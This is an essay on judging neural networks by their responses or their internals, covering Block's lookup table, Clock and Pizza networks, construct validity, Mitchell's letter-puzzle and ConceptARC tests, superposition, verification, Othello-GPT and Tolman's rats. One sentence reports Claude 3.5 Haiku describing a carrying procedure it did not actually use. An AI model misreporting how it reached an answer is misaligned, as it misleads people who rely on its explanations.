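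The limit on a network's size helps an examiner who treats conversation as evidence of intelligence. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even at only 10,000 bits per conversation, it could hold at most 1.6 billion conversations, a negligible share of 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations. If it replies sensibly for an hour to an interrogator who chooses every remark freely, it cannot be looking up whole conversations. We can therefore learn a good deal more from the responses of a network of known size than from those of a machine that could be any size.

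The limit on storage does not rule out every machine that fakes intelligence by combining a modest store of conversations with some tricks. Block noted that ordinary people misread questions, lose interest and ramble, so a machine that only has to do as well as they do could rely on such a combination. His model was Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program of the 1960s, which responded to the word "father" in a remark with something like "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?"

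A behaviourist who relies on the limit on size also makes a concession. When critics proposed adding to the definition that the machine must avoid an exponentially growing search, Block replied that this was a condition on its internal processing, so they had accepted psychologism. A limit on size is a very mild condition, since one could check it by weighing the machine, but the examiner is then judging by a fact about the machine as well as by its replies.

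### Networks that match on the outside

Researchers have since built networks that do the same job in different ways and are small enough to examine. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that draw a picture by taking the coordinates of each point and outputting its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked and the software bred variations from the networks that had drawn them. One line of descent ended in a network that drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used ordinary training to make another network draw the same skull.

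The two pictures look almost identical. The researchers mapped each unit's activation across all the points to see how the networks drew them. The bred network's maps were orderly and reflected the symmetry of the face, whereas the trained network's maps looked like a patchwork. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink while it remained a skull. In the trained network, such a change tended to distort the picture in ways that matched no feature of a face.

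An evaluator can check the network's output at every point in the picture, because the number of points is limited, so there is no sampling error. The difference between the networks appears when someone changes them. That matters to an engineer who plans to train a network further, but hardly at all to someone who only wants a picture of a skull. However, these are tiny networks that each draw one image, and Kumar and colleagues only hypothesise that large models are disorganised in the same way.

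An older example is *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which examined small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 8 + 7 = 3 on a twelve-hour dial. The networks represent each number as a point on a circle. Some use what the researchers called the Clock algorithm and add the two angles, like turning the hour hand by eight hours and then by seven more. Others use the Pizza algorithm, which finds the point midway between the two numbers and works from its direction. For 11 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 1, and doubling 1 gives the answer, 2.

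Both kinds of network can answer every question correctly, but the Pizza algorithm has a weakness when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. If they are at angles α and β on a circle of radius 1, their midpoint is |cos((α − β)/2)| from the centre. This distance is 0.87 for 2 and 4, and 0.5 for 11 and 3. It is zero for 10 and 4, which lie opposite each other, so their midpoint has no direction. Pizza networks compensate by arranging the numbers on several circles in different orders. Even so, a Pizza network's confidence in the right answer, unlike a Clock network's, depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The answers alone don't reveal this difference, but an examiner who also records the probabilities may detect it without looking inside either network.

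*Gears vs Behavior*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses when such differences matter in practice, using the example of two boxes that each have a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. One box contains three gears and the other five, but their wheels turn in exactly the same way. Someone who has recorded the crank and the wheel hundreds of thousands of times can predict the wheel's motion very well without knowing which box it is. That becomes a problem if a motor turns the crank faster than any hand could, or a switch disconnects some of the gears. A person who has seen the gears can work out what will happen in both cases.

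The corresponding events for a neural network are an unfamiliar kind of input and a change to the network itself, such as further training or the removal of parts. If neither is likely, knowing the mechanism adds little to a large set of test results, and *Gears vs Behavior* accepts this. Looking inside a gearbox also shows immediately how it works, which is not true of an opaque network.

### Scores and the properties they stand for

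Companies and researchers often want to claim more about a model than that it will keep doing well at the same task. In *Beyond Behavior*, Amir Konigsberg (2026) distinguishes performance claims from construct claims. "GPT-4 scores 86% on MMLU" is a performance claim (MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects), while "GPT-4 has a broad understanding of language" is a construct claim. A construct is the property a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning or understanding, as distinct from the score. A test has construct validity if it measures that property.

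The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity in 1955. According to Konigsberg, they were opposing the view that a property is whatever its test measures. Edwin Boring had expressed that view in 1923, when he wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". If Boring were right, no intelligence test could be wrong about intelligence. Konigsberg thinks AI researchers adopt Boring's view whenever they call a set of questions a reasoning test and then treat a high score as proof of reasoning.

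He compares this with psychology before the cognitive revolution. Studying only behaviour gave the behaviourists repeatable experiments, but no good explanation of why a child says "I goed". The child can hardly have copied this from adults, and seems to be following an internal rule. According to Konigsberg, people who test AI took over a similar restriction from Turing without much discussion. It did little harm with chess programs, because few people inferred from a win that the program understood the game. But language models can sit examinations in law, medicine and mathematics, and the claims about them have grown much faster than the evidence. Developers also train these models to write what people rate highly, so an interrogator's impression that a model is intelligent may partly reflect that training.

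Konigsberg states the argument formally. Let o be a response, and let M(o) be the set of all mechanisms that could produce it. Some of these mechanisms solve the problem step by step, others recall a similar problem, and others exploit the question's phrasing. The examiner sees o but not which member of M(o) produced it. Konigsberg holds that no better test of the same kind can remove this underdetermination.

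He proposes four commitments for evaluators. They would treat a score as evidence of performance, not of cognitive properties. They would collect evidence about the process, for example by inspecting the network, altering the questions or disabling parts of the model. They would develop theories of which responses each process should produce. And they would follow a learner through its training, because a sudden jump in ability or a temporary setback may point to a different process than steady improvement would.

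Konigsberg acknowledges that the comparison with psychology has limits. Psychologists already knew that people have thoughts and were arguing about whether science could study them, whereas nobody knows whether the computations in a neural network count as reasoning. He argues that this uncertainty is another reason not to infer reasoning from behaviour alone. He also accepts that internal inspection is too immature to replace behavioural tests and wants it to supplement them.

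The first of his commitments is stronger than his argument supports. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) examines a similar rule, which he finds in the work of other critics of AI testing. Under this rule, behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is some theoretical reason to expect the ability. Rushing translates the rule into probabilities and finds that it has an absurd consequence, because failing a task would count as evidence that the learner has the feature on which the ability is supposed to depend.

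A simple calculation also shows why a score should count for something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner that reasons passes a certain test 90% of the time and one that doesn't passes it 60% of the time. A pass is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely from a learner that reasons, so an examiner who sees a pass should become a little more confident that the learner reasons. Because a pass is only weak evidence, the calculation supports Konigsberg's more careful statement that behaviour alone is not enough.

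Konigsberg's main example raises a bigger difficulty. Researchers added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, something like "There were also 15 books on the shelf" in a problem about the price of apples. In some conditions accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, although the correct answers had not changed. Konigsberg says the researchers discovered this by moving beyond the behavioural framework, but they only changed the input text and marked the output. Skinner did the same kind of thing, without abandoning behaviourism, when he changed the task to expose his pigeon's preference for red.

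Altered questions also weaken the formal argument. A second question rules out mechanisms that could have given the first answer but not the second, and each further well-chosen question rules out more. No question can separate mechanisms that would answer every possible question identically, and the lookup table shows that these may deserve different verdicts. But that is a much smaller problem than being unable to tell recall from reasoning at all.

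The researcher who adds the sentence about the books departs from strict behaviourism in one respect. She suspects that the model matches each problem to one it remembers, so she chooses a change that would cause errors in a model that does this but not in a model that works out the answer. Like the teacher who diagnoses a pupil's subtraction, she is doing cognitive evaluation from responses alone. The result is less clear than Konigsberg suggests. He says that the extra sentence would not confuse a person who understands arithmetic, but it often confuses schoolchildren. The study he cites for the drop also dates from 2023 and tested GPT-3.5 among other models.

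### Inferring a process from responses

Psychologists had to learn to infer mental processes well from people's responses, because responses were nearly all they had. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of three-dimensional block figures and asked whether each pair showed the same object from different angles or two mirror-image objects. Right and wrong answers alone would have shown only that people can do the task.

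Shepard and Metzler also timed the answers. As Konigsberg describes the result, the time rose in a straight line with the angle between the two objects, by about one second for every 60 degrees. If people had compared lists of features, such as the number of blocks in each arm, they should have needed about the same time for every angle. The straight line suggests that they mentally rotate one object at a steady rate until it matches the other.

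The line is good evidence that something in the process takes time in proportion to the angle, but it is not evidence of how the mind stores the object. Konigsberg goes too far in writing that the line constrains the process so tightly that it must mirror physical rotation. Psychologists later had a long dispute about whether mental images resemble pictures or descriptions, and John Anderson argued in 1978 that, in some cases, behaviour cannot distinguish between models with quite different structures.

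In 1960, George Sperling flashed a grid of letters, typically three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People could usually report only four or five letters, but Sperling suspected that they had taken in the whole grid and that it faded while they were speaking. To test this, he sounded a tone after the flash to indicate which row to report. The tone should never help if people had no brief store of the whole grid, and it should help however late it came if the store was permanent. People could report nearly all of the row when the tone came at once, and fewer letters the longer it was delayed, which fits a store that fades rapidly.

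Researchers have fewer chances to use timing with language models, because a typical model does about the same amount of computation for each token whether the question is hard or easy. But they can freely vary the questions and see where the model starts to fail.

### A test for memorising

In 1958 Jean Berko tested children on a familiar task, forming plurals, using invented words. She showed them a picture of a creature called a wug, then a picture of two, and the children called them "wugs". They could not have memorised the plural of a word they had never heard, so they must have applied a rule.

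Konigsberg suggests using both kinds of novelty, with some problems that have a familiar structure and new content and others that have a new structure and familiar content. Suppose that a learner has practised many problems like this one: "Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5. How many are left?" The answer is 3 × 12 − 5 = 31. The examiner can vary it in three ways:

- **Familiar structure, new content.** Tomas fills 4 crates with 17 lemons each and drops 9. How many are left? (4 × 17 − 9 = 59)
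- **New structure, familiar content.** Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils, and 5 pencils in each box are broken. How many are sound? (3 × (12 − 5) = 21)
- **New structure, new content.** Tomas fills 4 crates with 17 lemons each, and 9 in each crate are rotten. How many are good? (4 × (17 − 9) = 32)

The examiner considers three hypotheses. The learner may have memorised problems and their answers. It may apply a fixed rule, multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the third regardless of the wording. Or it may work out what to do from the wording. All the numbers in this table are invented. The percentages are the scores each hypothesis predicts, and the last column gives the results of an imaginary test with ten questions of each kind.

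| Structure and content | Memorising | Fixed rule | Working from the wording | Right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | 95% | 95% | 95% | 10 |
| Familiar structure, new content | 30% | 80% | 80% | 8 |
| New structure, familiar content | 20% | 5% | 40% | 3 |
| Both new | 20% | 5% | 40% | 4 |

To compare two hypotheses, the examiner works out how probable the results are under each and divides one probability by the other. The outcome is called the likelihood ratio. If one hypothesis predicts a success rate of p and the other a rate of q, then k right answers out of n contribute a factor of

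(p/q)ᵏ × ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The second row favours working from the wording over memorising by a factor of (0.8/0.3)⁸ × (0.2/0.7)², or about 209. The third row contributes a factor of 1.07 and the fourth 2.85. The first row contributes exactly 1, because both hypotheses predict the same score there, and more questions of that kind would not change this. The product of the factors is about 635, so an examiner who began by thinking memorising ten times as likely should now think working from the wording about 63 times as likely.

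Almost all the evidence in this comparison comes from the problems with new content, but they cannot show whether the learner is using the fixed rule, which does just as well on Tomas's lemons. The problems with a new structure can show this, and together the last two rows favour working from the wording over the fixed rule by about 5,300 to one. An examiner who changed only the names and numbers would have concluded that the learner does more than memorise, and might never have noticed that it could be ignoring the words.

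The wrong answers are informative too. A learner that remembers the original problem will answer 31 to the question about Maya's broken pencils, and so will one that uses the fixed rule. On the question about Tomas's rotten lemons, the fixed rule gives 59, while the memoriser has no stored answer. A memoriser given a new structure with familiar content will find the problem familiar and readily give the answer to a different problem, so Konigsberg seems to be mistaken in predicting that it will do well.

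The likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses the examiner has thought of, and some fourth process might fit the results better. Like Hoeffding's bound, the calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. With a language model, the hardest part is knowing which problems are familiar to it, because its training text is vast and the company that trained it usually keeps the text secret.

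### What the tests find in language models

One way to avoid the last difficulty is to make up content that is very unlikely to appear in any training text. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, describes how she and Martha Lewis did this with letter puzzles. A solver might be asked what pqr changes to if abc changes to abd, and the answer is pqs. Mitchell and Lewis gave some solvers an alphabet with certain letters swapped. If s and x were swapped, the answer would be pqx. In other versions they replaced letters with symbols such as % and &. People solved the altered puzzles about as well as the originals, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

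One would expect this pattern from a learner that depends on familiar content, but a model might also produce it by identifying the analogy correctly and then losing its place in a strange alphabet. Mitchell asks researchers to distinguish performance, what a learner does on a given occasion, from competence, what it can do under suitable conditions. Her example is a baby who does not search for a toy hidden under a cloth. Jean Piaget took this to mean that young babies don't know the toy still exists. Later psychologists suggested that they may know but forget to look, or cannot yet coordinate the movements.

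Mitchell based her account on a lecture she gave at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. She recommended six principles, taken largely from research on animals and infants, that researchers can follow without examining a network's internals. She advised them to be wary of seeing human qualities in machines, look for other explanations of a success and run controls to rule them out, vary the test items, ask about mechanisms, distinguish performance from competence, and study failures, including the failure of their own hypotheses.

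In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof, and in 1904 an official investigation found his abilities genuine. In a classic control experiment, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questioners who did not know the answer, and later hid the questioner's face. Hans failed both times, because he had been relying on small changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping. Using only the taps as evidence, Pfungst worked out how Hans got his answers, because he had guessed at a process and removed the cue it depended on.

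Mitchell's group looked for a similar gap between answers and process in some of the strongest reasoning models of the time, including OpenAI's o3. They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees several coloured grids changed by the same rule and must apply that rule to a new grid. Each puzzle is based on a simple idea such as "inside" or "horizontal". The models received the colours as code numbers, and the researchers asked them for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the models got the grid right, their stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3's rule did not fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid. The rule from Google's Gemini, which was about the size of the code numbers, fitted the examples but produced the wrong grid.

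A score based on the grids alone would therefore have overstated how often the models grasped the intended idea. When the models were given pictures instead of code numbers, they scored badly, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then misjudged the dimensions of the grid, so the score understated what they could do. Both conclusions assume that the models used the rules they stated. Mitchell's group found some evidence for this, since the rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced. But a model can state a rule that fits its answer without having used it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the one.

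Even careful controls can take a long time to settle a question. In 2007 psychologists reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped a climber up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, and found that babies preferred whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The first group's lead author replied in 2015 that the second group's changes to the puppets had hidden the climber's goal. In 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that such exchanges are rare in AI, where conference reviewers tend to dismiss replications as "incremental". AI models also change quickly, and a company may well withdraw one before researchers agree on how it solved a puzzle.

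## The case that neural networks can only be judged from outside

Pfungst, without examining the horse's brain, worked out how Clever Hans got his answers, and Mitchell recommends similar methods for language models. Some people doubt that anyone can do much better with a neural network, even with access to all its weights. The outside-only claim is that we can judge neural networks only by their responses. In the strong form of the claim, this is true in principle, whatever methods researchers may invent, while in the weak form it is true only because present methods of internal inspection are not good enough.

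Neither form is behaviourism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI systems for consciousness, notes that people often became behaviourists because they thought inner processes were inaccessible or too opaque to use, but that the doctrine does not depend on that belief. A strict behaviourist would give two machines with the same responses the same verdict even after seeing inside both. Someone who holds the outside-only claim can agree with Block that the mechanism matters and regret that we cannot inspect it. They can also practise cognitive evaluation, as long as they infer the mechanism from responses.

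Few people state the strong form outright. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came close in a 2018 interview with *Wired*, saying that it would be a disaster to make AI systems explain their decisions and that regulators should judge the systems by how well they perform. He argued that if there were simple rules for detecting a pedestrian in a picture, the problem would have been solved long ago. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) reach a related conclusion by studying training: some sources of opacity "may hence be irreducible". They also cite the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued in 2009 that humans, as finite reasoners, cannot know every step that matters in a computer simulation.

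The weak form has more support, though usually for particular purposes. Konigsberg thinks inspection is too immature to replace behavioural tests, and Friedman and Duede think existing probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. *Position* (2026), which argues for behavioural tests of AI systems, accepts that inspection can support strong claims about causes inside a system, but adds that researchers have difficulty turning such findings into general descriptions of behaviour that hold in other settings. Both Konigsberg and *Position* want inspection to be used alongside behavioural tests, and doubt only whether it is enough on its own.

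### No specification to check against

An inspector of ordinary software has something to compare it with. If the designers of a cash register wrote down how it should add prices, the inspector can check that the program follows their instructions. Neural networks come with no such document. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put it, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Engineers choose the training examples, the measure of error and the rule for adjusting each weight, which in its basic form is

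new weight = old weight − ε × g

Here g is the rate at which the error rises as that weight increases, and ε is a small number that sets the step size. The rule contains nothing about digits or carrying. The value of g depends on all the other weights at that moment, so each adjustment affects later ones.

Stein and Raidl compare this process to the complex systems that natural scientists study, in which a small change at the start can make a large difference later. They illustrate this with a formula from population biology, in which each value x produces the next value, 4x(1 − x). If x starts at 0.51, it is about 0.530 after ten steps, but if it starts at 0.52, it is about 0.996. Training can be sensitive in a similar way. In one experiment they cite, changing the range of the random starting weights changed the test error by up to 12%. In another, a network learned with one spread of starting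 weights but not with another. Engineers therefore choose such settings largely by trial and error.

Stein and Raidl suspect that some opacity is permanent because, they argue, removing this sensitivity would fundamentally change how networks learn. Their argument is about learning opacity, which is not understanding how training unfolds. They distinguish this from prediction opacity, which is not knowing what patterns the finished network has picked up. They expect progress on one to help with the other, but an evaluator can study a finished network without retracing its training. Biologists found out how the weakly electric fish detects its prey, though nobody can list the mutations that produced it. Researchers likewise recovered the Clock algorithm from networks that no one had programmed to use it.

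The missing specification does make inspection slower, because the inspector has to guess which procedure to look for. For a task such as addition, though, the right answers are known, and the specification lacks only the procedure the network uses to reach them.

### Several features in one unit

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out that the layers and activation patterns of large models do not map cleanly onto constructs such as working memory or analogy. Individual units are often no easier to label, because one unit can help represent many features, which are properties of the input that the activations track, such as whether a text is in French. If each unit responded to one recognisable thing, inspection would be fairly easy, because an inspector could write a dictionary of units and use it to read off what the network was doing.

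One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction across several units. For example, a network with two units could represent three features. We can draw each feature as an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a page, at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. One unit's activation gives the horizontal position of the arrow's tip, and the other's gives the vertical position.

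| Feature present | Angle | Horizontal unit | Vertical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text contains a number | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| The text is in French | 120° | −0.5 | 0.866 |
| The text is a question | 240° | −0.5 | −0.866 |

The horizontal unit responds to all three features, so it does not correspond to any single one. If it reads −0.5, the text might be in French or might be a question. An inspector who has both readings and knows the three features' directions can tell which. To measure a feature, she multiplies each reading by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adds the results. For a French text, the measure of "French" is (−0.5)(−0.5) + (0.866)(0.866) = 1, and the measure of each of the other features is −0.5. If she then replaces negative numbers with zero, she gets the right answer, 1 for French and 0 for the rest.

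The method becomes less accurate when features occur together. A French question gives readings of −1 and 0, so the inspector would conclude that both features are present at half strength. If all three features are present, their arrows cancel and the readings are both 0, the same as when none is present. This does the network little harm if the features are rare. If each is present in 5% of texts, independently of the others, the chance that a text has at most one of them is 0.95³ + 3 × 0.05 × 0.95², or about 99.3%.

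Superposition therefore prevents an inspector from reading features one unit at a time, but she can still read them if she knows their directions, unless the arrows cancel out. In that case the rest of the network cannot recover the features either, because it receives only the same two numbers. In a real network, the directions are hard to find because there are thousands of units, and the inspector does not know how many features there are or whether people have words for them. Researchers have built tools to search for the directions, but disagree about how far to trust the results.

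### A trillion weights in any order

A large model may have no explanation short enough for a person to follow. This is a more serious worry than the number of weights, which a computer can read even though no person could in a lifetime. Hinton's remark about pedestrians and the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found for small sums both suggest it. If the shortest accurate account of a language model's procedure ran to a million pages, nobody could understand the whole model by reading it, even with new tools.

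This seems to me the best argument for the strong form, but an evaluator seldom needs to understand the whole model. She may want to know whether the model relies on an irrelevant sentence, or which neurons favour answers between 150 and 180. Such questions can have short answers even if the whole model has no short description. Hinton's argument also does not settle what inspection might find. Programmers failed to write rules for recognising pedestrians when they had only pictures to study, but they can now study networks that succeed at the task.

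Another difficulty is that the units have no natural order. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units, which are units between the input and the output. Its output is

v₁f(w₁x + b₁) + v₂f(w₂x + b₂)

where the v's are the weights from the hidden units to the output. If we swap the two units along with all their weights, we only change the order in which we add the two terms, so the output is the same for every x. Ten hidden units have 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orderings, all of which compute the same function. A hundred units have about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷.

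If f turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone, we can also double w₁ and b₁ and halve v₁ without changing any output. We can repeat this indefinitely, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same responses.

This rules out comparing two networks weight by weight, since the seventh unit of one may not correspond to the seventh unit of the other. But a reordered network also works the same way as the original. An inspector who changes a unit's activation will measure the same effect on the answer wherever the unit sits in the list.

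### Proofs about every input

A held-out test covers only a sample of a network's possible inputs, but the builders of an aircraft warning system would prefer a proof that covers all of them. The weights make such a proof possible. If every unit turns negative totals into zero, each unit is either off or passes on its total unchanged. For any fixed pattern of units on and off, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and a computer can quickly check whether a forbidden output can occur. But a network with n such units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units, which is too many to check one by one.

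In 2017 the computer scientist Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete. A method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve many other hard problems, such as fitting a school's lessons into a timetable without clashes. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

Katz and colleagues also wrote a program, Reluplex, that can often avoid checking most of the patterns. They tried it on 300-unit networks from a prototype system for keeping drones clear of other aircraft. For one network they proved that, throughout a given range of situations, it advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Later programs can handle much larger image classifiers, though they mostly prove that small changes to a particular picture leave its label the same. They are still far from being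 able to prove claims about the general behaviour of large language models.

Unlike the difficulties of superposition and scale, this one comes with a proof that better tools cannot remove it, provided that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Even so, it is a poor reason to judge a network from outside. Katz and colleagues asked whether any input leads to a forbidden output, which is a question about the network's responses. Someone without the weights would have to try every input to answer it, and could easily miss a rare failure by testing only a sample. The theorem also concerns the hardest cases, so it does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify, and it does not prevent a researcher from discovering what procedure a network follows.

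### Networks that outsiders may not open

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. A company or government may keep an algorithm secret. The people it affects may lack the technical skill to read it. Or the opacity may arise from machine learning itself, because programs don't reason as people do when they fit a mathematical function to masses of data.

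A single refused loan could involve all three. The bank may decline to show the applicant the network that scored her. If it does show her, she may see only a file of numbers. An engineer she hires to examine the file may also be unable to explain why the network gave her a low score.

Each kind of opacity has a different remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy, and an expert can supply the missing skill, but opacity that arises from the method calls for research. Stein and Raidl rely on a similar distinction when they point out that a network's designers may not understand how it learns, even with full access to the process.

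A customer may well be right that she can judge a chatbot only by its responses, but that is because she lacks access to the model. The company's engineers could examine its internals. Arguments that neural networks can be judged only from outside often gain some plausibility by confusing secrecy with opacity, since most researchers are not allowed to look inside the best-known models.

### What complete access allows

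The main reply to the claim that neural networks can only be judged from outside is that they are unusually easy to experiment on. A neuroscientist can record only a small part of a human brain's activity in detail, and cannot restore the brain to its exact state before an experiment. A researcher who has a network's weights can record every activation, change one, rerun the same input and compare the results.

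*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a case in which editing a network's activations answered a question that reading them could not. Researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. This did not establish that the model was keeping track of the board, because its activations might have contained only the list of moves, from which the probes had learned to work out the position. So the researchers edited the activations to change the state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which is good evidence that the model was using the information the probes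 had found.

Recordings from inside a network can also settle questions that can't be settled from its responses. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes two small networks that respond to each input with the same probabilities. In one, four units feed signals back to each other, while in the other, signals travel in only one direction. Consciousness research uses a measure called φ for how far a system works as an integrated whole, and it is 0.28 bits for the network with feedback and zero for the other. No number of tests that set the input and read the response can distinguish the two networks. An examiner who records one interior unit can identify the network at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and one who records all four units needs about four trials.

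The same paper gives a reason to want complete access. In one family of networks, if several units go unrecorded, about a third of φ remains undetermined however long the other units are recorded. Neuroscientists who record a few cells at a time may face this problem, but researchers who can record every unit of a network do not.

Goldstein and Levinstein use complete access in an argument about whether language models have beliefs. Some philosophers, called representationalists, hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in producing its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein say that we have much less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to what happens inside them. They conclude that, as researchers come to understand these models better, it will become clearer to representationalists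 whether the models have beliefs. (A chatbot will take as many tests as we like, so the shortage of behavioural evidence is presumably one of variety. Much of what a model does is write text, and its answers can change when someone rewords the question.)

The argument depends heavily on the words "as researchers come to understand". Researchers today have perfect access to the numbers but do not fully understand them. The argument therefore counts against the strong form, since it shows that the evidence is accessible, but not against the weak form. It also offers little to someone who agrees with Dennett that having beliefs means behaving in ways that beliefs best explain. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs.

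*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) shows how little a complete description can explain. It responds to people who deny that language models have minds because the models are "just doing matrix multiplication", the arithmetic that combines activations with weights. Matrix multiplication produces everything a model writes, so this description doesn't help us predict any particular answer. If we say instead that a model can work out what other people believe, we can predict how it will do on new puzzles about beliefs.

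Someone with the weights can predict a network's answer exactly by doing all the multiplications, but that is the same as running the network, so she learns only what she would have learned by asking it the question. Internal inspection adds something when it gives her a shorter description that also covers questions she has not asked, or when she can change part of the mechanism and see what follows. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that explanations at different levels need not compete, just as an account of someone's nerve cells need not replace an account of their reasons. Describing a network as "just matrix multiplication" is therefore no evidence that it lacks a procedure people could understand.

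### What the six reasons support

None of the six reasons establishes the strong form of the claim. Exact proof will probably always be hard, but this limits guarantees about a network's responses, and those guarantees are even harder to obtain without the weights.

| Reason | What it supports | What would remove the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training leaves no specification | Weak form | Ways to discover a procedure without knowing in advance what to look for |
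| One unit takes part in many features | Weak form | A reliable way to find the directions that stand for features |
| Scale | Weak form, and possibly a limited strong form | Short, accurate descriptions, if they exist |
| Units can be in any order | Weak form, and only against comparing weights one by one | Methods that track a unit's effects, which researchers already have |
| Exact proofs are hard | A strong limit on proof, but not the outside-only claim | A quick method for NP-complete problems, which probably does not exist |
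| Outsiders lack the weights | Only a lack of permission | Disclosure |

In its strong form, the claim is that no one could ever judge a network by anything except its responses, so one clear case of judging by the inside refutes it. The two networks that differ in φ are such a case, although they are tiny. A limited version could still be true of large models. Perhaps no person will ever understand how a whole language model works, because the shortest accurate account of it is too long. Evaluators could then still inspect the parts that bear on a particular question, but they would have to judge the model as a whole by its responses.

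## How each approach defines learning

Examiners who rely on different evidence can disagree about whether and when a learner has learned something. The standard example is an experiment on rats that Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published in 1930. Some of these rats did most of their learning about a maze on the eleventh day or later if learning is a change in behaviour, but in the first ten days if it is the acquisition of knowledge.

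### Rats that found food on day 11

Tolman and Honzik used a maze with fourteen T-shaped junctions. At each junction, one arm led onwards and the other was a blind alley. Once a day they put each hungry rat in at the start, let it find its own way to the end, and counted an error every time it entered a blind alley. There were three groups:

- The always-rewarded rats found food at the end of the maze every day.
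- The never-rewarded rats never found food there.
- The late-rewarded rats found none for ten days, and then found it every day from day 11.

The always-rewarded rats made steadily fewer errors. The never-rewarded rats improved only a little and, according to the University of Central Florida's online textbook, continued to average more than 15 errors a run. (A rat could enter the same alley more than once.) The late-rewarded rats did about as badly until day 11. They found food that day only after finishing their run, so it could not affect their errors until day 12, when their errors fell sharply. In Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure covering 17 days, they appear to make fewer errors over the last seven days than the always-rewarded rats.

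On day 12, the late-rewarded rats had found food only once before, yet they ran the maze as well as rats that had found it on eleven runs. If rats needed food in order to learn the route, the late-rewarded rats would have run only as well as the always-rewarded rats did on day 2, when they too had found food once. The maze had fourteen junctions, which allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different sequences of turns, and a rat could not learn the right one from a single meal at the end. The rats must have learned much of the route on their unrewarded runs. Tolman called this latent learning, meaning learning that stays hidden until the animal has a reason to use it.

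The Tufts University course handout *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* credits the experiment with separating what an animal has learned from how it performs on a given day. The baby who does not search for a hidden toy raises the same problem. Under this distinction, learning is a change in competence that performance may not reveal.

People often draw a stronger conclusion from the experiment than it supports. Ormrod (2008) says only that the results cast doubt on Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that animals learn a response because reward strengthens it. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found several making bolder claims that he counts as errors. These include the claims that the experiment proves beyond doubt that rats can learn without reinforcement, and that behavioural theories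 cannot explain the result. The experimenter lifted each rat out of the maze when it reached the end, which the rat may well have found rewarding. Some psychologists also suggested that rats tire of blind alleys. Either idea might explain why even the never-rewarded rats improved a little.

### What the unrewarded rats had learned

The two definitions disagree about how much a rat learned, as well as when. Tolman and Honzik treated the never-rewarded and the late-rewarded rats alike for ten days, so both groups presumably knew the route about equally well on day 10. Someone who defines learning as acquired knowledge will therefore say that the never-rewarded rats had learned the route too. But those rats had no reason to avoid the blind alleys, so their behaviour changed little, and someone who counts only changes in behaviour will say that they learned very little, then or later.

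A behaviourist can give a better answer by saying that the rats had acquired a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Sugar in a bowl is soluble because it would dissolve if dropped into tea. Similarly, the rats that had never been rewarded would take the right turns if they found food at the end. The behaviourist can say this about the rats' responses without referring to maps or knowledge.

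Experimenters can work out when rats acquired the disposition by introducing food on different days for different rats. H. C. Blodgett did this in 1929, giving one group food from the third day and another from the seventh. In both groups, errors fell sharply after the first meal.

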